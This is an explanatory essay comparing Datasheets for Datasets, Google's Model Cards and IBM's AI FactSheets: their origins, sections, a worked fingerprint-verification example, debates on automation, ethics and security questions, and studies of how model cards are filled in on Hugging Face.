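# IBM's AI FactSheets, Google's Model Cards and Datasheets for Datasets: a comparison

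## What are datasheets, model cards and FactSheets?

Datasheets, model cards and FactSheets are standard forms of documentation for artificial intelligence (AI). A datasheet consists of written answers to questions about why and how people made a dataset, what it contains and how others should use it. A model card is a short document on one trained model, the program that a learning algorithm produces from data. It gives the model's intended uses and its measured performance for different groups. A FactSheet is IBM's document on an AI service or model, covering its purpose, performance, safety, security and lineage. An AI service is a function that customers call over a network, such as translation or face analysis, and may combine several models trained on several datasets.

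Datasheets came first. The first draft of *Datasheets for Datasets* is dated 23 March 2018, and Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2020) is a revised version. IBM's researchers proposed FactSheets in August 2018. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) followed in October. Eight of its nine authors worked at Google, and the group presented the paper at a conference in Atlanta in January 2019. Timnit Gebru, who did much of the datasheets work at Microsoft before moving to Google, co-wrote both the datasheets and model cards papers, so those two proposals were not independent of each other.

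### The gap in documentation

In 2018, a developer could download a dataset or rent a face-analysis service and get almost no written information about how well it worked, or for whom. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested how well commercial services from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ could guess a person's gender from a photograph. The test set contained portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. IBM's service had an error rate of 34.7% for darker-skinned women and 0.3% for lighter-skinned men.

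A customer who read the suppliers' documentation would have learned none of this. No supplier reported results on an existing benchmark (a standard test set) for gender classification, and none mentioned its training data. Microsoft conceded that its algorithms "may not always be 100% precise". Face++ disclaimed any warranty of accuracy in its terms of use.

Mitchell and colleagues noted that systematic errors in face detection, criminal justice and the filtering of toxic comments came to light only after release, once the people harmed had complained. Such errors often start in the data. Gebru and colleagues compare a biased dataset to a faulty capacitor, whose effects spread through the whole circuit, and cite the automated hiring system that Amazon cancelled because it amplified the technology industry's gender bias.

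### Datasheets

Gebru and colleagues took both the name and the idea of datasheets for datasets from electronics, where every component, however simple, comes with a datasheet that lists its operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. Real capacitors, for example, depart from their shared idealised mathematical model in ways that may ruin one circuit and make no difference to another, so the designer has to know what the departures are. Similarly, a collection of faces that works well enough for one task may be useless for recognising people from around the world if it leaves out most populations.

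The questions fall into seven groups that roughly follow the life of a dataset: motivation, composition, collection process, preprocessing (with cleaning and labelling), uses, distribution and maintenance. Under motivation, the creators explain why they made the dataset and who funded it. Under composition, they state whether the dataset identifies subpopulations, such as age groups, and whether a reader could identify individuals. The collection questions cover who gathered the data, how much crowdworkers were paid, and whether the people described gave consent and can withdraw it. The preprocessing questions include whether the creators kept the raw data, which matters because text reduced to word counts can't be used for tasks that depend on word order.

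Gebru and colleagues worded the datasheet questions to discourage simple yes-or-no answers, and they advise dataset creators to read all the questions before collecting any data.

The 2018 draft also had seven groups of questions, but they were divided differently. The last group covered legal and ethical considerations, and creators had to address consent, privacy and possible harm there. The revision moved the questions on consent and sensitive data into the composition and collection groups, and created a separate group for uses. Creators therefore reach the consent questions while planning the collection, when they still have time to ask people.

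The analogy with electronics is imperfect because a component's datasheet is backed by international standards that specify how to test the component. The International Electrotechnical Commission, which issues these standards, involves close to 20,000 experts in its work. Dataset makers had no comparable standards. A datasheet for a dataset is the makers' own account of it, and Gebru and colleagues say that they do not offer it as proof of what the dataset contains.

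### Model cards

A model trained on good data can still fail some of its users, and a description of the data will not show how often. Mitchell and colleagues therefore proposed the model card, a one- to two-page record of the model itself. It has nine sections: model details, intended use, factors, metrics, evaluation data, training data, quantitative analyses, ethical considerations, and caveats and recommendations.

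"Model Cards for Model Reporting" draws on several precedents, including electronic datasheets and TRIPOD, a reporting guideline for prediction models in medicine. Its entry on out-of-scope uses is borrowed from the warning labels on food and toys. One sample warning is not to use a model on texts shorter than 100 tokens, the word-like pieces into which software splits text. The paper draws most heavily, though, on the testing of cars and drugs. Car makers got crash-test dummies with typical female characteristics only after researchers had found that women were more likely than men to suffer serious head injuries in side impacts. Doctors overdosed women with drugs that companies had tested only on men.

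From these cases comes the core of the model card, disaggregated evaluation: the developer reports performance separately for each group or condition, and for combinations of them. The *Gender Shades* results show what the practice adds. These are the error rates that Buolamwini and Gebru measured:

| People in the photographs | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 6.3% | 10.0% | 12.1% |
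| Men | 2.6% | 0.7% | 5.6% |
| Women | 10.7% | 21.3% | 20.3% |
| Lighter-skinned people | 0.7% | 4.7% | 3.2% |
| Darker-skinned people | 12.9% | 16.5% | 22.4% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Darker-skinned men | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Darker-skinned women | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |

A supplier that published only the top row could have called its product ready for market. Splitting the results by one characteristic at a time helps but can also mislead. Face++ had a higher error rate on darker faces (16.5%) than on lighter ones (4.7%). Yet it did slightly better on darker-skinned men than on lighter-skinned men, so it did worse on darker skin only among women.

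Results for combinations of groups are called intersectional, a term from legal scholarship that Kimberlé Crenshaw began. Mitchell and colleagues describe a case from that scholarship, a failed 1976 lawsuit against General Motors. The women the company hired as secretaries were all white, and the Black people it hired as factory workers were all men. The judges reasoned that because the company hired both women and Black people, it could not be discriminating against Black women.

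A model card's "factors" section covers equipment and surroundings as well as groups of people, since a face detector may do worse with a certain camera, in poor light or in humid air. The developer lists the factors likely to affect performance and the factors actually tested, and explains any difference between the two lists. Requiring this explanation is useful because it obliges a developer who had no test images labelled by skin type to say so.

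The developer uses the "metrics" section to say which kinds of error the card reports and why. The false positive rate is the share of true "no" cases that the model marks "yes", and the false negative rate is the share of true "yes" cases that it marks "no". People who run a surveillance system will want a low false negative rate, while the people under surveillance will want a low false positive rate. Mitchell and colleagues recommend reporting all the error types and saying which ones the developers prioritized. Some formal definitions of fairness also use these rates. A model satisfies "equality of opportunity" if its false negative rate is the same for every group, and "equality of odds" if its false positive rate is also the same. A reader can check either one if the card reports the rates separately for each group. Estimates for small groups are less reliable, so Mitchell and colleagues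 also ask for confidence intervals.

"Model Cards for Model Reporting" says that a card should ideally describe the training data as fully as the evaluation data. If the training data is proprietary, the paper accepts basic details of how the groups are distributed in it. It also concedes that a card's honesty depends on its maker, and that cards are unlikely to be standardised tightly enough in the near term to rule out misleading ones.

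### FactSheets

IBM's researchers started with customers' needs. In August 2018, VentureBeat reported that Aleksandra Mojsilovic, head of AI foundations at IBM Research, and her colleagues were proposing voluntary "factsheets" for AI services. Mojsilovic compared them to nutrition labels and the information sheets that come with appliances. Their formal name, "supplier's declaration of conformity", came from the industrial practice IBM copied.

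A supplier's declaration of conformity is a supplier's written assurance, with evidence, that its product meets stated requirements. *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a primer from the US standards institute NIST, describes how someone sets requirements for a product, someone tests, inspects or audits the product against them, and someone then attests that it passed. Supplier's declarations and product certification are both forms of attestation. IBM's researchers thought a declaration would be enough for most AI services, though an outside body might later certify those with the highest stakes, as happens with children's toys.

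FactSheets only partly followed the model of a declaration of conformity, which states that a product meets set requirements, because AI services had hardly any requirements to meet. IBM's researchers knew of no standard even for testing how well a service performs when its inputs drift away from its training data. The first FactSheets would therefore have to describe tests in the supplier's own words, but the researchers hoped that later ones could cite standard test protocols.

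Others were already documenting datasets and models, but IBM's researchers proposed documenting the whole service for three reasons. First, application developers never handle the datasets and models inside a service. They send it a request and use the result, and one request may pass through several models. Second, these developers tend to know less about machine learning than the data scientists who built the service, so a clear description in a standard form is more valuable to them. Third, a service can be unsafe even when each of its parts is safe. For instance, a speech recogniser with a tolerable error rate might feed a translation model that turns each small slip into a wrong sentence, and separate documents on the two models would not reveal this problem.

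This last reason seems the strongest. Better datasheets and model cards might in principle make up for a developer's lack of expertise, but even the best description of the components can't replace testing the assembled system.

IBM's list has five categories of questions. The statement of purpose covers what the service is for and whether a human checks its output before it is used. Under basic performance, the supplier names the test datasets, gives the results and explains how an outsider could verify them. The safety questions are about unintended harm. They cover bias, the explainability of outputs, changes in the data over time, and whether people harmed by the service have any means of redress. The security questions cover how someone could attack or abuse the service, and whether the supplier has tested it against inputs altered to fool it.

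Lineage, the last category, is the record of which data, settings, versions and tests produced a given model or service. This record is for audits. If a service causes damage, an investigator should be able to find out which version was running at the time and how its makers trained it.

Suppliers may answer "proprietary" to a question in a FactSheet. IBM's researchers gave the example of a company that sells fraud detection to health insurers and will not reveal its algorithm. It could still name the class of algorithm and show sample outputs with explanations. The researchers knowingly left this loophole because they wanted the scheme to be voluntary at first and expected customers to favour suppliers who disclosed more.

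IBM later drew up FactSheets for single models as well as for services, and it let each organisation choose its own questions. A set of questions written for a particular kind of reader is called a FactSheet template. Dobrin (2020), announcing IBM's plans to sell the method as software, described the template as the part that defines what information a company collects about its models.

### How the papers cite one another

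The March 2018 draft of "Datasheets for Datasets" also called for a "datasheet for models", which would document pre-trained models and the interfaces through which customers use them. IBM's FactSheets and Google's Model Cards both fit that description.

IBM's researchers presented FactSheets as a continuation of the work on datasheets and the Dataset Nutrition Label, another 2018 format for describing data. They said they were shifting the focus from individual components to how the whole system functions. The FactSheet form also requires suppliers to attach a datasheet for each training dataset or, if none exists, to answer the relevant datasheet questions in the form itself.

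Mitchell and colleagues call model cards a complement to datasheets. The revised text of "Datasheets for Datasets" calls model cards "follow-up work" and lists IBM's factsheets alongside them, but doesn't use that phrase for the factsheets.

The link between model cards and FactSheets is weaker and rests partly on a mistake. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a model card could accompany datasheets, nutrition labels, data statements (a similar format for language data) or factsheets "describing datasets" behind the model. For factsheets, they cite IBM's August 2018 paper, which is about services. IBM's *A Methodology for Creating AI FactSheets* (2020) divides the field into documents for datasets, models and services, and places FactSheets with services. The mistake most likely came from compiling the list in haste. A FactSheet does include questions about training data, so the description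 has some basis, but it leaves out what IBM thought was new. IBM's researchers cited model cards in a later version of their paper. Neither group acknowledged taking anything from the other, and the similarities between their documents may come from datasheets or simply from the problem they shared.

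## How do the three overlap, and how do they differ?

Datasheets, model cards and FactSheets differ mainly because they describe different things and are meant for different readers. The table compares them as first proposed and includes IBM's 2020 changes where they matter.

| | Datasheet | Model card | FactSheet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | One dataset | One trained model | An AI service or a single model |
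| Author | The dataset's creators | The model's developers | The supplier; from 2020, staff in several roles |
| Main readers | Dataset creators and users | Developers, buyers, policymakers, affected people | Business customers; from 2020, each role inside a company |
| Length | No set length; about 50 questions | One to two pages | A short statement to 100 pages or more |
| Emphasis | Origin of the data, consent, suitable uses | Performance for each group | Performance, safety, security and lineage of the whole service |
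| Training data | Full description | Full description if possible, otherwise the basic distribution of groups | A datasheet for each dataset, or answers to the datasheet questions |
| Security | No dedicated questions | No dedicated section | A category of its own |
| Updating | New datasheet for each new version of the data | New card for each release of the model | New version after each change; old results stay |
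| Automation | Rejected | Not discussed | Planned for nearly everything |

### What the forms have in common

All three forms cover intended uses, unsuitable uses, data and bias, but they require different information. On bias, dataset creators explain whether anything about the data or its collection could lead to unfair treatment. Model developers measure error rates for each group. Suppliers filling in a FactSheet say whether they looked for bias and tried to correct it. If they tried to correct it, they give bias estimates from before and after, and describe how the correction affected other performance measures.

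One form can also be attached to another. *FactSheets* (Arnold, Bellamy and colleagues, 2018) asks suppliers to attach the datasheets for the datasets they used in both training and testing. A company that builds a service out of other companies' models could also attach FactSheets for those models. Arnold and colleagues expected demand from customers to lead to this, much as retailers pass their shoppers' demands on to manufacturers.

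### One service, three documents

Arnold and colleagues wrote a sample FactSheet for a fingerprint verification service sold by a fictional company. A lock sends the service a fingerprint and an identity number, and the service checks whether they match. The lock then opens or stays shut based on the result, with no human check.

The supplier reports an equal error rate of 3.7%. Verification software can accept an impostor or reject the right person, and a stricter setting reduces false acceptances but increases false rejections. The equal error rate is the error rate at the setting where the rates of false acceptance and false rejection are equal. At that setting, the service would accept 3.7% of impostors' attempts and reject 3.7% of legitimate ones. The sample FactSheet doesn't explain the term, even though it is meant for customers who know less about machine learning than the supplier.

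A lock maker would probably want a stricter setting. At the setting that let in no impostors during the test, the service rejected 12.4% of legitimate attempts. Matching took 0.44 seconds on average, which matters to people queuing at a door, but neither the datasheet questions nor the model card sections cover speed.

The supplier admits that the service works less well for manual workers and children, and that people it wrongly rejects have no means of redress. The supplier saw no systematic differences between groups when it checked for bias, but it ran that check on its employees and other office workers in the same building. It answers "Proprietary" when asked how it monitors drift, the loss of accuracy as conditions change. The training data came from fingerprint databases on the internet. When asked about consent, the supplier says it did no "further due diligence" on them.

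A model card would add error rates by group. Mitchell and colleagues' sample card for a smile detector gives four kinds of error rate by age and gender, with 95% confidence intervals. The false discovery rate, the share of "smiling" predictions that are wrong, is much higher for older men than for other groups. Men as a whole have a higher false negative rate than women, so the detector misses more of their smiles. The card also states that the results do not cover race or skin type.

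A similar card for the fingerprint model would quantify the supplier's remark about manual workers by reporting how often the service rejects their legitimate attempts. A factory owner needs that number because a 5% rejection rate would be a nuisance, while 40% would make the service useless. Mitchell and colleagues also suggest testing a model meant for a uniform workplace on two sets of people, one that resembles the workforce and one that includes harder cases such as children and the elderly. The fingerprint supplier's office workers would make up only the easier set.

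Arnold and colleagues also want suppliers to break results down by group, and they say that a real supplier would answer in much more detail. But FactSheets put less emphasis on results by group than model cards do. A developer can't complete a model card without addressing such results, while a supplier can complete most of a FactSheet and deal with them in a sentence.

A datasheet would add the history of the fingerprints. The creators of the databases would say how they collected the prints, whether the people knew, consented and could later withdraw, and how long anyone may keep the data. They would also name the sensor, which affects performance as well as ethics, since the supplier warns of "extremely poor performance" on images from other types of sensor.

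Most of the information in a datasheet is available only from the dataset's creators. The FactSheet form has a place for it, but even in IBM's own example the fictional supplier answers only "No", so the customer gets a FactSheet without a datasheet.

### Readers and templates

Datasheets are meant mainly for the people who create datasets and the people who use them, though Gebru and colleagues thought that policymakers and the people described in the data might also benefit. Model cards are much shorter but are meant for a wider readership. Mitchell and colleagues list seven kinds of reader, from machine learning specialists to people affected by a model, who might use the card to seek a remedy. One or two pages probably can't serve all of them well. A specialist wants confidence intervals, while someone denied a loan by a model needs to know what the model does and whom to contact.

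IBM's answer, in *A Methodology for Creating AI FactSheets*, was to write different documents for different readers. IBM's researchers had by then made FactSheets for nearly two dozen models and concluded that "one size does not fit all". The methodology has seven steps:

1. A FactSheets team interviews future readers about their work and the decisions they have to make.
2. The team interviews the people who know the facts, and finds out which facts software can record and which need a person.
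3. It writes a FactSheet template from what it has learned.
4. It tries to fill in the template itself, to find gaps and unfamiliar terms.
5. The people who built, tested and run the model fill in a real FactSheet.
6. Readers imagine doing their jobs with it, say what is missing or confusing, and rank the items by importance.
7. The team improves the template and repeats the process for other readers.

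The researchers advise starting with a half-hour conversation with one person in each role. Typical roles are the business owner who orders the model, the data scientist who builds it, the validator who tests it independently and the engineer who keeps it running.

IBM's researchers illustrate the FactSheets method with a model that detects objects in photographs. A software developer who finds the model in IBM's public catalogue gets a template of ten questions, including what the model is for, what its inputs and outputs are, and when it performs poorly. The researchers also imagine a city using the model to sort residents' photographs of damaged property and send out repair crews. The city's ethics board would need a different template, focused less on the model's design and more on whether a photograph could be traced to the phone's owner. The board might also ask whether the model does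 worse on pictures of crowded streets, causing richer, less crowded neighbourhoods to get more repairs.

*A Human-Centered Methodology for Creating AI FactSheets*, a 2021 revision by Richards, Piorkowski and colleagues, suggests inviting affected people, such as patients or loan applicants, to help design the template. This goes further than giving them a card to read, because they can influence which questions the company has to answer.

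Tailoring makes the documents harder to compare. Mitchell and colleagues hoped that users would compare models by reading their cards side by side, and IBM's original proposal likened FactSheets to the energy labels on appliances, which work because they all look alike. Two companies that each follow the 2020 methodology will probably produce different templates. *Improving governance outcomes through AI documentation* (Winecoff and Bogen, 2024) reviews 37 proposed frameworks and 22 empirical studies, and lists customisation against standardisation among the trade-offs an organisation has to settle. Tailored templates seem better for colleagues working on the same model, but a fixed form is more useful to a customer choosing between suppliers, even if it covers some topics badly.

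*Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022) notes that IBM's process may produce something close to a model card, but that it gives more help with planning the work and dividing it between roles. By 2020, the clearest difference between FactSheets and model cards was therefore how people wrote them.

### By hand or by machine

Gebru and colleagues explicitly opposed automating the writing of datasheets. They wanted creators to think about what they were doing while they could still change it, and creators could skip that thinking if a program filled in the answers. Arnold and colleagues hoped for "automation of nearly the entire FactSheet" by the software that builds and runs a service, because they considered the form laborious to complete and wanted a secure record that an auditor could check.

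Winecoff and Bogen distinguish the process of documentation from the finished document. Gebru and colleagues value both but insist on the process. IBM's 2018 proposal focused mostly on the document, and software can record many of its contents more reliably than a person can. People make mistakes when they copy out training settings, version numbers and test results, and they tend to stop doing it when a deadline approaches.

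The number of models and datasets is another argument for automating documentation. Zhang, Li and colleagues point out in *MetaGAI* (2026) that sharing platforms such as Hugging Face host more than two million of them, many from people without the time to document them. In *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025), Appel prefers tools that guide a human writer, but accepts automatic documentation when there would otherwise be none.

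Language models can now do a fair part of the work of writing model cards. In *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM*, Toma, Grewal and Bezemer (2026) had one write cards for 48 popular models from the files that came with them. A jury of other language models judged 26 of the cards (54%) entirely correct. The other 22 each had one to three faulty sections out of 34. Most errors were discrepancies with the cited source, such as a wrong dataset size, but about 23% were claims the files didn't support.

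Stronger models will presumably make fewer such mistakes, but two other results suggest a limit they won't remove. Toma and colleagues found that the research papers accompanying the documented models contributed most to the generated cards, so the program was largely rearranging what people had already written. The generated text also differed most from the human-written cards in sections that required interpretation, such as recommendations and the reasons for choosing a dataset.

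Zhang and colleagues had three language models draft documentation from papers, code and web pages. The drafts were very similar on ethical considerations, mainly because the sources contained so little on the subject. If developers never considered who might be harmed, a program working from their files can only leave that field blank or make something up.

IBM's own list of questions already made automating "nearly the entire" FactSheet look optimistic. One question is about the trade-offs the supplier made between people's rights and its business interests, which no build tool records. The 2020 methodology is more modest, and under it some facts still need "a knowledgeable human". Richards and colleagues report that when three IBM teams tried the method, a complete FactSheet took up to 24 working hours. About half of that time went on getting readers' comments and revising the text, and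 better software could shorten the rest.

Gebru and colleagues seem right about reasons, consent and foreseeable harm, which take up more of a datasheet, and IBM seems right about measurements and versions, which take up more of a FactSheet. This difference in content explains much of their disagreement.

### Where to put the ethical questions

The datasheets and model cards papers handle ethics differently. Gebru and colleagues drafted a section of legal and ethical questions, but broke it up after product teams at two large American technology companies tended to avoid such questions when they were grouped together. On lawyers' advice, they also stopped asking whether a dataset complied with regulations and asked factual questions instead, so that engineers would not have to give legal opinions.

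Model cards have a separate section called "ethical considerations". Developers are expected to say there whether the model uses sensitive data, whether it could affect matters such as health or safety, what harms it might cause and to whom, and what they did to reduce the risks. Mitchell and colleagues argue that thinking through these questions is worthwhile even when it doesn't lead to a precise solution. Developers who can't estimate a harm should write that they considered it and that it remains unknown.

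A separate ethics section helps readers. A regulator or journalist knows where to look and will notice if the section is empty, but could easily miss an unanswered question about consent among a dozen others on data collection. Scattering the questions works better for writers, because a team can't skip ethics by leaving one section blank.

The smile detector card offers some support for spreading ethical questions through a document instead of giving them their own section. Its "ethical considerations" section states only that the faces belong to celebrities and that the developers inferred no new information about them, and doesn't mention possible harms. The more important admission, that the results leave out race and skin type, is under "caveats and recommendations". Model Cards introduced the ethics section, but its own example has little in it, so developers with less time for documentation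 will probably do no better.

Still, Gebru and colleagues give no figures for how often teams avoided the grouped questions, and the questions' wording may matter as much as their position. *Model Cards Revisited* (2025) reports that some forms for documenting data contain more explicit ethical questions than model cards do. A developer can satisfy a heading with a sentence about celebrities, but would find it harder to answer "Did the individuals in question consent?" with one. A company could also ask the questions stage by stage and print the answers together.

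### Does security set FactSheets apart?

Of the three original forms, only the FactSheet has a category for security. Appel's 2025 proposal is a good test of whether this difference matters, because it describes what Appel, who was concerned with security, found missing from Model Cards and Datasheets.

Appel would add a tenth section to model cards, in which developers would describe how attractive a target the model is, where its data came from, how they protected the model itself, how they limit attempts to copy it or extract private data through repeated queries, and what security tests they ran. Appel would also add four questions to datasheets: whether the dataset's purpose makes attacks more likely, whether its creators processed the data to guard against them, whether anyone has attacked the dataset successfully before, and whether there will be security updates.

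FactSheets include questions on security, while Model Cards and Datasheets have no section or questions specifically for it. Since 2018, the FactSheet questions have covered attacks, abuse, how the supplier protects users' data and what it will do after a breach. Appel writes that existing standards, "Model Cards, Data Sheets and others", lack such questions, but this is not true of FactSheets, which Appel mentions only as a form of model documentation.

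FactSheets' lead on security is smaller when the details are compared. Appel includes limits on the number of queries and a history of attacks on the data, neither of which is on IBM's list. The answers in IBM's fingerprint example also lack detail. The supplier names two kinds of attack that it tested and writes "We take security very seriously" under "other comments". It says that the service passed the tests but gives no results.

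More detail also carries a risk, as Appel acknowledges, because attackers can read public documentation too. A FactSheet supplier can reply "Proprietary", but readers then can't tell whether it is keeping a defence secret or doesn't have one. A template for internal use seems better, since a company's security staff can read answers that it doesn't publish.

IBM's FactSheets document the whole service, so they can cover login checks, limits on use and activity logs, which a document about the model alone will tend to omit. AI developers now publish long reports called system cards with major models. *Blueprints of Trust* (2025) finds that most of these reports concentrate on the model and leave out the other components and the controls that protect them.

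### Who vouches for the contents

All three documents depend on the honesty of the people who write them, and those people often have reasons to withhold information. "Datasheets for Datasets" acknowledges that a datasheet can expose a company to legal risk or reveal trade secrets, but it offers no method of checking the answers.

Mitchell and colleagues suggest using model cards alongside outside audits and deliberate attempts to make the model fail. They also want developers to evaluate models on public datasets so others can repeat the tests.

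Arnold and colleagues worried that suppliers would choose test conditions that flattered their products. They proposed standardising the tests precisely enough for customers to reproduce the results. They also wanted FactSheets to be permanent, so that a supplier could add results but never remove any, and each change to the service would require a new version. This would stop a supplier from deleting an embarrassing figure, but not from omitting it in the first place. The fingerprint supplier, for instance, says it used six measures of accuracy but gives results for only five. Any customer could test the service through its ordinary interface, but the supplier says no third party has done so.

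## Are they filled in well, and which of them spread?

Like the fictional fingerprint supplier, real developers leave gaps in their documentation. IBM's researchers saw this when they asked developers to write FactSheets for their own models, and later studies of public model cards found whole sections missing. Even so, model cards spread furthest in public, while companies came to use FactSheets internally.

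### FactSheets in practice

In *Experiences with Improving the Transparency of AI Models and Services*, Hind, Houde and colleagues (2019) first interviewed six data scientists about how they might use a FactSheet. Some wanted to understand a model they had inherited, and others wanted to compare models or explain one to a manager with no training in statistics. The researchers then recruited nine IBM developers and showed each a sample FactSheet with 39 questions and answers. Each developer wrote a FactSheet for their own model, as if for a catalogue where strangers would choose between models.

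Six of the nine later tried again with only ten questions, in one-hour sessions with a researcher. They liked the shorter form but still found it difficult and slow, so length was not the main problem. The developers struggled to guess what a stranger would want to know. They also knew their models so well that they left out what a newcomer would need. The researchers found two exceptions, in human resources and finance, where the writers knew exactly who would review the document.

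Some developers had forgotten what they did. For one FactSheet, it took several hours over two days to work out how a data scientist had changed the training data, even though the dataset had only 1,000 rows and 25 columns and the data scientist was still available to ask. The answer eventually turned up in an old code file. Software could have logged each change as it happened.

Software would have helped less with bias. Most developers assumed that bias wasn't an issue for their model and answered "not applicable", even when the researchers' follow-up questions showed that it could be. Hind and colleagues warn that even developers who know how to measure bias may just state that the data contains no protected characteristics, such as race or sex, without looking for other information that correlates with them, as a postcode often does with race. The researchers suggest that when people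 often mark a question "not applicable", software should take them through a series of smaller questions instead.

The study covered nine developers at one company, so it can show what goes wrong but not how often. It also tested a fixed list of questions, which IBM soon replaced with templates tailored to their readers.

*Evaluating a Methodology for Increasing AI Transparency* (Piorkowski, Richards and Hind, 2022) reports a three-month study of the tailored method in a healthcare AI organisation. Staff there worked on FactSheets for four models and finished two. One covered models that help investigators of Medicaid fraud find the relevant insurance rules, and the other covered a model that predicts the risk of death during a hospital stay. The researchers interviewed six people who wrote the FactSheets and ten who read them.

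One writer tried to save time by skipping the interviews with future readers and adapting an example from IBM's website. Much of the result was wrong for its readers, and the team had to rewrite it. After that, the other writers talked to readers first. Through the method, the staff also found needs they had not documented before, such as regulatory requirements and the technology needed to run a model.

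Nine of the ten readers preferred the FactSheets to the documents they had used before. The tenth already knew the existing documents for her model and saw no benefit. Readers mostly liked having everything in one place. One recalled having to go from colleague to colleague for information and ending up with "some old weird spreadsheet". They still found gaps. A business analyst wanted to know what counted as a good score, and a researcher wanted definitions of bias and explainability. Each writer spent between 6 and 24 hours on the work.

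These results are encouraging but weak as evidence for tailoring. All three researchers had helped to devise the method, no patients took part, and there was no comparison group using a fixed form. The readers may have liked the tailored questions, or just having one tidy document. The interviews also measured satisfaction, which doesn't show that the answers were correct.

### Model cards on Hugging Face

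Hugging Face gives each model a page where its developer can post a card, so researchers can count what developers actually write. Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024), in *What's documented in AI?*, took a snapshot of the site from 1 October 2022, when it held 74,970 models. Only 32,111 of them (42.8%) had a card, but those models accounted for 90.5% of downloads. The researchers used a program to detect each section by its keywords:

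| Section | All 32,111 cards | Cards of the 100 most downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Citation | 14.4% | 67% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Developers mostly described how they had trained the model. They already have the settings when training ends, but finding out where the model fails takes more work. Over time, the share of cards with a training section rose, while the shares with evaluation and limitations sections fell. Of the 639 environmental sections, 542 matched the standard text of two automatic model-building tools, so people had apparently written only 97 themselves.

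Even among cards with an evaluation section, only 26.9% discussed actual results there, or about 4% of all cards. Those results tended to be averages over a whole test set. Most developers had therefore adopted the format without its central idea, which is to report results separately for each group.

Liang and colleagues also tested whether better cards attract users. One of them, a Hugging Face employee, wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation. Each card took 40 minutes on average, which is far less time than a FactSheet takes but leaves no time for new tests of the model. The researchers uploaded 26 cards in one week of November 2022 and 16 the next. They compared average weekly downloads in the three weeks before and after the upload, and made the same comparison for 92 similar models whose cards they didn't change.

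In the second batch, downloads rose by 29.0% (95% confidence interval 10.6% to 47.5%), while downloads of the comparison models did not change significantly. In the first batch, they rose by 2.2%, against 2.4% for the comparison models. Liang and colleagues suggest that the Thanksgiving holiday may have hidden an effect in the first batch. This is unconvincing, because the holiday, on 24 November, fell within three weeks of both uploads. The second batch had only 16 models, so the most we can conclude is that a good card may increase downloads. Downloads are also an odd measure of a card's success, since a card should sometimes lead people not to use a model.

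More recent studies find fuller cards for popular models and similar gaps elsewhere. The largest, *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026), examined the 97,940 models with over 100 downloads, out of more than 2.9 million on the site. It used a program to turn each model's page into an "AI bill of materials", a machine-readable list of what went into the model. The basic fields needed to identify a model were always complete, but information on limitations, responsible use and environmental impact was often weak or missing.

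A program can miss a limitation mentioned under an unusual heading, so studies based on close reading are a useful check. In *Learning From the Best* (2026), 12 of 18 popular cards contained material on intended uses, limitations, risks or misuse. In *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025), more than 90% of 100 cards covered the model's architecture and evaluation metrics. About 60% mentioned unsuitable uses, and only about 20% discussed interpretability, meaning how well people can understand how the model reaches its outputs.

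That 90% can't be compared directly with the 15.4% from 2022 to show how much evaluation has improved, because one figure comes from 100 selected cards, the other comes from every card on the site, and the researchers counted in different ways. The link with popularity is more reliable, since *AdaQE-CG* (2026) and Liang and colleagues both report that popular models have more complete cards. This helps most users, because most downloads are of popular models. Someone who picks an obscure model for an unusual task gets less information and probably needs it more.

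### Documentation for datasets

The evidence on datasheets is less direct, because the available studies mostly examine whatever documentation a dataset has, whether or not its creators followed the datasheet questions. *Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories* (2025) covers 100 popular datasets from Hugging Face and three other sites. The datasets' creators were best at explaining how to use the data. They wrote very little about how the data was created or who would maintain it, although Gebru and colleagues had given each subject its own group of questions.

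Like developers writing model cards, dataset creators tend to include what helps someone get started and leave out what might make that person hesitate. *Datasheets Aren't Enough* (2025) reports that papers on new datasets at major conferences describe the people who label data, and their perspectives, sparsely and inconsistently. *AdaQE-CG* found less complete documentation for datasets labelled by crowdworkers, possibly because nobody oversaw the whole process.

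*Datasheets Aren't Enough* credits datasheets with making dataset papers more uniform, which helps both reviewers and creators. It objects that a complete datasheet doesn't show whether the data is good. A creator could honestly answer every question about a dataset full of wrong labels, so this is more a limit of the method than a failure of the people who use it.

### Different routes

Model cards had an advantage in public because they were short and Hugging Face gave developers a place to put them. The site's own guidelines and the 2018 paper are both documented influences on the sections its cards usually contain. The cards also commonly include items that were not in Mitchell and colleagues' nine sections, such as instructions for getting started.

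For the most advanced models, the short model card grew into the system card. According to TAIRC's *Model Cards, System Cards, and Evaluation Reports*, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration uses "system card" for a document on a whole AI system, which often combines several models. That is close to IBM's idea of documenting a service, but the similarity alone doesn't show that system cards came from FactSheets. In practice, companies use "model card" and "system card" loosely.

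The documents have become much longer than the one or two pages Mitchell and colleagues wanted. Workroom Productions (2026), a software tester's website, counts six pages of assessment in the system card for Anthropic's Claude 3.5, from June 2024, and more than 200 in the one for Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026. Free Systems' *Model Cards*, a site that turns these documents into trading cards, gives a length of 28,000 words for the document on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026.

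One reason for the growth is that the models do more. A smile detector has one task, so its error rates fit in a small table. Free Systems' summary for GPT-6 Astra covers advanced mathematics, unfamiliar games, scientific work and business processes, which no single error rate could describe. The Mythos Preview document also covers the risks of releasing the model, its honesty and evasiveness, and its reactions to an irritating, repetitive prompt, and it includes an analysis by a psychologist. Most of this would have had to fit under "quantitative analyses" and "ethical considerations" in the 2018 template, and would belong mainly to basic performance and safety in IBM's scheme.

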